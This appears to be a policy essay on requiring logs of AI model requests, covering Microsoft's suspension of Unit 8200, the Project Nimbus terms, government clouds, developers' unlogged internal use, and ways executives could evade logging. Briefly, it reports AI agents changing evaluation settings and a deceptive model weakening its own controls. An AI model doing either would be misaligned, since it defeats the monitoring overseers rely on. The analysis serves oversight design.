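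Unit 8200 had apparently already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's cloud. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's account that the Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes, which the unit hastily moved. Ynet's analysis *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also reports that the unit withdrew its data before Microsoft disconnected it. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's final report mentions a planned move to "a competing cloud platform" but attributes this to public reporting, and Amazon has not confirmed it.

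The unit had plenty of time to copy its data, since 8,000 terabytes would take about seven and a half days over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, and Microsoft had announced its review 41 days before it acted. Refusing access to a closed frontier model would be more effective in this respect, because the customer never has a copy of the model. It would have to find another company willing to supply the same model, or settle for a different one.

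### The terms of Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract in 2021. Some of its terms appear in documents that Israel published or in officials' public statements, and others are known only from leaks. The table separates the two. The public evidence comes mainly from The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). The leaked material comes from The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) and from a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, which The Wire republished as *No restrictions and a secret wink*.

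| Question | Public documents and statements | Reported from leaked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whose terms apply? | A tender overview says only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. Israel's Finance Ministry calls them confidential | Google and Amazon agreed to put the contract above their own terms |
| What may Israel do with the services? | "Any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue | Anything that does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology |
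| Can a supplier cut Israel off? | A ministry lawyer told reporters that, under the tender requirements, "the answer is no" | No, even if Israel breaches the supplier's terms. A supplier that tried would face legal action and heavy penalties |
| What can the supplier see? | Amazon says it has no visibility into customers' workloads | Google expected "very limited visibility" |
| How long does it last? | No public statement on the full term | Seven years at first, with extensions of up to 23 years, according to a Google report |

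Google has repeatedly said that its terms of service and acceptable-use policy govern Nimbus. The tender overview appears to contradict this, but one of Google's internal reports suggests that Israel agreed to follow the acceptable-use policy, so Google's statement may be partly true. The same report says that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be settled in the way "most advantageous to the customer". It also describes the policy as aimed at things like computer viruses and sexual images, and rates the risk of Israel violating it as relatively low.

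Google knew about these limits before it bid. A Google lawyer warned executives in December 2020 that the company would have to accept "a non negotiable contract" and that Israel could change the terms unilaterally. A consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal advised withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google estimated that a cloud region in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and other companies. In 2022, The Intercept reported that Israel's state customers, including the defence ministry, had access to Google Cloud's full range of AI tools.

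The leaked contract also reportedly requires Google or Amazon to signal Israel secretly if a foreign court orders the company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company would have to pay Israel within 24 hours of handing over the data, in an amount based on the foreign country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). If even that payment would break the court's order, the company would pay 100,000 shekels instead.

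Google called the suggestion that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". Amazon said it had no processes for getting around confidentiality orders. Neither would say whether it had ever made such a payment. Israel's Finance Ministry called the suggestion that Israel compels companies to break the law baseless, but said both companies had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests". It declined to disclose those obligations. In April 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that Amazon had ignored its letters about Nimbus and that Google had promised answers but taken no meaningful action.

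An acceptable-use policy gives a host the right to refuse a customer only if the customer has not negotiated that right away. Microsoft still had that right in 2025 partly because it had lost an Israeli cloud tender. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* says that Microsoft challenged the award to Amazon and Google in court, then withdrew. Amazon and Google reportedly won partly because they were willing to accept Israel's conditions. If Unit 8200 did plan to move its recordings to Amazon, it was choosing a company that had reportedly promised never to cut off its access.

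### What a logging condition would have changed

A log of AI requests would have helped only if the unit had used Azure's AI services to transcribe, translate or search the recorded phone calls, because storing an audio file involves no request to a model. If the unit had used those services, the log could have shown that one account was translating a very large number of private conversations from Arabic.

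Microsoft may already have had some of these records, since Azure stored prompts to OpenAI's models by default. Nothing public shows whether the ministry had an exemption or was using those models for this work. But Microsoft considered customer content off limits "in this type of investigation", so even a complete log would not have helped unless the contract allowed someone to read it.

An independent reviewer could have made such a log usable. Microsoft's contract could have allowed an outside law firm like Covington to open a sample of logged requests after a credible allegation, and to tell Microsoft only whether those requests broke its terms. The logs would have been more useful still if Microsoft had required them for all of the ministry's subscriptions, since the ministry could otherwise have moved the work to a subscription without them.

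The victims of surveillance would have good reason to object to this log. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, or roughly 54 KB of text, so transcripts of 200 million hours would take up about 11 terabytes. If the unit had sent them all to a model, a full-text log would have contained a second, more easily searched copy of millions of people's private calls. For this kind of work, a host should probably keep hashes and usage figures for most requests and the full text of only a small sample.

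If the leaked terms of the Nimbus contract are accurate, a host that demanded logs after signing and then suspended Israel for refusing would be breaking the contract. Prosecutors abroad would also struggle to obtain any logs that were kept, because Google, according to its internal reports, must "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" foreign governments' requests for access. If a foreign court ordered disclosure in secret, the officials under investigation could learn of the order from the reported payments.

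A host might avoid the clause by leaving a model out of its catalog. Israel may use any service "in the supplier's catalog", but the public overview does not appear to oblige the suppliers to add every new model. Google or Amazon could tell Israel that Anthropic's retention rule barred them from supplying Claude Fable without storage, and they would be refusing before there was any service to suspend. Israel might answer that its power to change the terms covers this too. The government marketplace for other companies' software has an even broader rule, which reportedly excludes any "permitted use" restrictions.

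Any host that wants to require logs from governments therefore has to do so before it bids, and it may lose the contract to a rival that doesn't. The hosts' home government could prevent that by making logging compulsory for exports of frontier AI services. But it might be reluctant to impose this rule on an ally, and even more reluctant to impose it on itself.

### Claude in AWS GovCloud

Anthropic's rules on retention and review also cover Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, AWS's separate cloud for sensitive but mostly unclassified government work. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026) doesn't say whether the 30-day limit used elsewhere on Bedrock applies in GovCloud.

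The announcement describes the model as being for "regulated industry customers" and does not mention government agencies. This may be because earlier in 2026 the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. A defence contractor is probably a more typical customer for Fable in GovCloud than the Defense Department.

The same announcement says that eligible customers will be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but it doesn't say whether agencies can qualify. If they can, an agency could hold the only record of misuse by its leaders, like the ministry in the earlier example. With ordinary retention, AWS could refuse an official's instruction to delete the record.

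AWS could also suspend an agency that broke its rules, but would probably do so only as a last resort. Standard federal contracts generally require suppliers to keep working during a dispute, and AWS depends on the government for other business. The government can also retaliate against a developer through export controls, as the June shutdown of Fable showed.

### Classified clouds

Some US government work runs in separate clouds that are not connected to the public internet. Amazon opened a region for top-secret work in 2014 and one for secret work in 2017, and Microsoft runs similar regions. In 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to compete for up to $9 billion of cloud work at every level of classification. Anthropic said in 2025 that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using versions of Claude built for them.

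The companies publish much less about how they monitor AI in these regions. Neither AWS nor Anthropic appears to have said whether the retention condition applies there, how long any records last or who reviews them. The condition could work technically, because software inside an isolated cloud can check a setting and store a prompt just as Bedrock does. But a developer outside could not receive the prompts or alerts unless the government released them, and reviewers would need security clearances.

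Nimbus shows how security clearances can prevent a cloud provider's employees from telling it what they know. Google's internal reports describe a team of Israeli employees with clearances who would receive government information they could not share with Google. If such a team saw AI being misused, its members might be unable to tell the managers who could end the service. Secrecy rules could put Amazon's cleared staff in a similar position.

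They would still have some lawful ways to report a problem. Employees of American intelligence contractors can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency, and through that office to Congress's intelligence committees. The inspector general could also demand the agency's logs. However, inspectors general have limited independence. The defence secretary can stop some of their investigations on national security grounds, but must then give Congress an explanation. President Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

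The developer probably has the most freedom to refuse before it delivers a model to a classified cloud. It could require a log that the agency's leaders cannot delete, and require the agency to send copies of the log's signed root to an inspector general and a congressional committee. The root reveals no prompts, so it might be possible to release it from a classified system. Anthropic held out for conditions in its dispute with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 and lost federal business as a result. A competitor with fewer conditions could take its place.

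## Rented clusters, owned clusters and the developer's own use

The logging conditions at Amazon and Google apply to customers, but the first people to use a new frontier model are usually the developer's own staff. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A host's rule for customers would not have covered Anthropic employees' use of the model during that time.

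Employees also have more freedom than customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often give employees "helpful-only" models, which are built to comply with any request. Some employees can rewrite a model's standing instructions, and internal models may be able to read the company's private code or start training runs. Employees have no customer account and no bill that an auditor could compare with a log.

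Developers use much of their computing for their own research and development. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving customers, according to Downing's estimate in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Most of the money went on research and development, which includes training models and handling staff's own requests. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and customers, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

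### What developers record about their own staff

Outsiders know little about which internal requests developers log. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a former OpenAI employee reviewed public statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and worried that most internal use was unmonitored. The post advises readers to assume that a company can't see everything its staff do with its models unless the company specifically says it can. Because the post relies on public statements, it could miss monitoring that a company hasn't disclosed. OpenAI must keep at least some records, since it reported that in July 2026 several of its AI agents had run commands on its research computers and changed evaluation settings.

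The former employee wants developers to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs and follow up anything worrying. As models improve, the developer should also be able to step in while a request is running. The main concern is that a deceptive model could weaken the controls meant to contain it, because staff already use models to write security code and analyse safety tests. For the same reason, the logging software should run on machines that the models can't change.

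Forethought wanted internal logs partly to guard against misuse by the people instructing the models. The same log can also help catch a misbehaving model, but the developer's security team shouldn't be the only one reading it for both purposes. That team is well placed to spot a misbehaving model, but it works for the executives who might be misusing one.

Logging only a sample would cost less and would probably catch a model that misbehaves often, but it would work less well against a careful person. If an executive sends 400 requests over several weeks and the developer logs 1% of them, a reviewer will see about four, and each may look like ordinary work when read alone.

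A complete log would attract spies, because researchers' questions to an unreleased model are among a developer's most valuable secrets and the log would store them all together. Executives could also search it to find out which employee was drafting a complaint to a regulator. Splitting the decryption key with an outside body, as a host could do with customers' prompts, would reduce both risks.

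### What reporting laws ask for

Three sets of rules require large developers to report on their internal use of AI. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's comparison from January 2026.

| Rules | What they ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No definition of "extensive" internal use, no independent check |
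| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, registration of developers | The same gaps, and no protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A safety framework and reports of serious incidents, including for models a company puts into service for its own use | Developers decide which changes to a model need a new assessment |

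On this account, a developer could meet all these duties without recording who asked its models what. It might tell California in a quarterly summary that insiders could misuse a model, but California would have no way to check whether the chief executive had misused it.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose one report format for all three sets of rules, with a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable model internally. Signs of insider threats would go to regulators in confidence. Regulators could also ask for the report to include the share of internal requests that the developer logs and the number of accounts exempt from logging, neither of which would reveal any research.

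### What a host can observe on rented machines

Developers run much of their internal work on machines rented from a cloud host, which normally sees billing and technical data but not prompts. Heim and colleagues examined what a host can learn from this data and how easily a customer could disguise it.

| Data | What the host can infer | Can the tenant disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most computing the tenant can have done | Almost impossible |
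| Power use and network traffic across the cluster | Whether the tenant is training a model or serving one | Yes, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | Yes, with a similar loss of speed |
| Code, prompts and answers | What the tenant is actually doing | The host does not normally collect this |

A tenant billed for 10,000 chips for 30 days has had at most 7.2 million chip-hours. The host can look for patterns in chip use and network traffic to work out how the tenant used those hours. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The machines would exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the internet. A model that serves the public exchanges data with its users all day, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

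Researchers trained classifiers to recognise such patterns using data from more than 3,000 jobs. The best was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten types of AI model was running. Other classifiers needed only the power readings. Heim and colleagues warn that commercial clusters are more varied than these test sets, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

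Training and serving have also become harder to tell apart. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successful attempts, which involves much the same computation as answering users. An AI agent writing code for the developer's staff also looks similar, so a host might work out that a cluster is running a finished model and still not know whether customers or employees are using it.

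Misuse by one person would use far too little computing to notice. Suppose an executive sends 400 requests of 2,000 tokens each, and each chip processes 1,000 tokens a second. The requests would take about 13 minutes of one chip's time, or roughly a millionth of a day's work for a cluster of 10,000 chips.

Some hardware can also keep data encrypted while a chip processes it. On ordinary rented machines, a host might be able to read a tenant's prompts by changing its systems. Encryption would make that much harder, even under a court order. The host could also lose its detailed readings from each chip, because such readings can reveal something about the data. It would still have its billing records and could measure the cluster's power use and traffic volume.

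A developer could also use signed statements from the same hardware to prove that a model was running behind an approved logging program. Heim and colleagues think this kind of proof needs more development.

### What a lease could require

A host could also require logging in the lease. The developer would have to run a logging program in front of every copy of its frontier models on the host's machines, whether staff or customers were using them. For each request, the program would send the time, the user's account and salted hashes of the prompt and answer to a log keeper independent of both companies. The developer would keep the encrypted text. An outside auditor could inspect the system and tell the host only whether the developer was complying.

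Even an independent log keeper would not know about a request that bypassed the logging program, so the auditor would also have to look for copies of the model running without that program.

The host's billing data would help with that search but might not reveal small omissions. Suppose the developer rents 10,000 chips and says it uses 4,000 of them for training. The log should account for roughly as much work as the other 6,000 could do. If the auditor's estimate is accurate to within 5%, the log could omit the work of 300 chips without anyone noticing. One copy of a frontier model needs far fewer chips than that. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits in the memory of 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

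It isn't always obvious which company should put such a clause in its lease. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's projects, in which a company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows money to buy Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Separate companies own the five data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the buildings, supplies the space to Anthropic and helps operate the equipment. Google covers some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees most of the equipment loan.

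Fluidstack is the closest of these companies to an ordinary host. The lenders may have more influence, because they are paying out their $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the machines arrive. They could have made logging a condition of each payment.

However, lenders want reliable rent. If a breach of the logging clause let the landlord switch off the machines, Anthropic might stop paying, and the lenders would probably charge more interest to cover that risk. An extra quarter of a percentage point on the full loan would cost about $86 million a year. Lenders would probably prefer a fine, since the machines would keep running and earning rent.

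Some landlords would also be poor choices to keep the logs. In August 2026, Anthropic announced data centres that will belong jointly to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and funds run by Macquarie, an Australian financial group (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*). A landlord partly owned by a foreign government could require logging, but neither Anthropic nor the US government would want the landlord to read the logs.

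### Who owns the computing power

Of the five developers below, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the machines they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 in Nvidia H100 equivalents, with 90% confidence intervals. The ownership data comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Computing power in use | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
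| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceX, with outside investors in some sites |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This concentration could help in enforcing logging through hosts, but only for the computing power they rent out. Meta has no cloud business, and the others use some of their chips for their own AI. Plenty of computing power is also outside the leading developers, since OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's total and all five developers in the table probably used less than half,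 by Epoch AI's estimate.

OpenAI and Anthropic are now moving into data centres built for them, though mostly as tenants. OpenAI has leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, which is owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is about five times the power of all OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, says OpenAI has switched from building computing capacity to renting it.

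Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Anthropic has since begun Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners find the land and power and manage the buildings while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

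Under these arrangements, the landlord could know less than a cloud host does. Amazon knows how many chips Anthropic rents from it and for how long. A company that supplies only a building may know little more than how much electricity the tenant uses. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so a landlord could estimate how much equipment was running. But the landlord would not notice 16 extra chips, because they would draw only a few tens of kilowatts on a campus that can supply ten million kilowatts.

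### Google as its own host

Google Cloud can refuse to serve a bank that won't accept a contract requiring usage logs. But when Google DeepMind's researchers use an unreleased version of Gemini, Google is both host and developer. Its cloud division could require logs from DeepMind, but both answer to the same chief executive, who could cancel the requirement.

Google also has the least need to rent computing power, because it owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, most of it built on chips it designed, according to Epoch AI. It rents some capacity from SpaceX, which could require a log for work on those machines, but Google could then move that work to its own.

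Meta and SpaceXAI are in much the same position, as are Amazon and Microsoft when they develop their own models. If one of these companies wanted a log that its leaders could not switch off, it would have to give an outside organisation some control over the log. Google, for example, could have an independent log keeper issue the receipts for DeepMind's requests, as the log keeper would for a customer's.

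### One sensitive request and four places to send it

Suppose a developer handles a billion requests a day. Customers reach its models through three clouds, and its staff use a cluster the developer runs itself.

| Route | Who runs the model | Requests a day | What the host could do about unlogged use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A, managed service | The host | 400 million | Refuse each request |
| Cloud B, sold by the host but run by the developer | The developer | 100 million | Suspend the customer's account |
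| Cloud C, rented machines | The developer | 300 million | Shut down the developer's machines |
| The developer's own cluster | The developer | 200 million | Nothing |

Suppose the developer's chief executive is under investigation by a regulator and asks the model which of the regulator's officials might drop the case under pressure. On Cloud A, the host would store the request, and the chief executive could not delete it. On Clouds B and C, the developer would hold the record, so the chief executive could order staff to erase it, and it would be lost unless someone outside the company had a copy.

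The chief executive would have no reason to use any of the clouds, because the company already runs its internal assistant on its own cluster, where the model is newer and has fewer safeguards. The three hosts could insist on perfect logs for 80% of the developer's requests and still have no record of the chief executive's request.

Suppose a new law also makes the developer log use of its own cluster. The chief executive could still ask an engineer to copy the model to two spare machines with eight chips each. Copying a 2-terabyte model at 100 gigabits a second takes less than three minutes. The unlogged copy would work just as well, but the engineer would know about it and could refuse or tell someone.

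A developer could make such copies harder to use by keeping its models encrypted. A key server would unlock a model only for machines that proved they were running the logging program. Any exception could require approval from two people, one of them from an outside body, so that the chief executive could not grant one alone. These controls would slow research, because researchers copy and modify models all the time, but the developer could limit them to its most capable finished models.

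The logging conditions work much better against outsiders. A defence minister who buys access through Cloud A can't reach the developer's own cluster without help from someone who works there. If all three clouds kept logs, the minister would have to recruit an employee to avoid being logged, and that employee might report the request.

### Who else could insist on a log

Nvidia would be reluctant to refuse chips to developers that keep no logs because, according to Epoch AI, its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Google has its own chips and could ignore a refusal to sell. Existing chips would also keep working after a supplier stopped deliveries, and a developer would need only a handful of them to use one model secretly.

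A law has the advantage that it can apply to the developer wherever its models run. Internal logging would be a new duty, and inspectors would need access to check it. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. However, lawmakers have not always considered internal use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the government to test for loss of control, but its penalties would apply only once a developer released a model to others.

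A law would do little to restrain the officials in charge of enforcing it. A government that wanted unlogged access could tell its inspectors to ignore a developer's cluster, or order the developer to leave the government's requests out of the log.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit team inside the company that reports directly to the board and brings in outside specialists where needed. One of its tasks would be to test whether the developer's logs capture the relevant activity. Ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills for this, so it would cost less than testing the models. Gomez and colleagues found that current external checks mostly don't cover internal use before release.

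With the board's backing, an internal auditor could also send a request from the chief executive's account and check whether it appears in the log, which an outsider posing as a customer can't do. This test would reveal an exemption from logging. Outside evaluators could run it too if a developer let them work inside the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals do not.

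These checks depend on a board willing to confront the chief executive. Anthropic's board looks unusually independent. A trust chooses most of the directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The directors could require internal logging and have auditors report to them about it. But the chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, chairs it. Mowshowitz also notes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

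Anthropic's board could probably restrain an executive acting alone, but it would have much less power over founders who had the employees' support. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he could replace directors who insisted on logging his use of the company's models.
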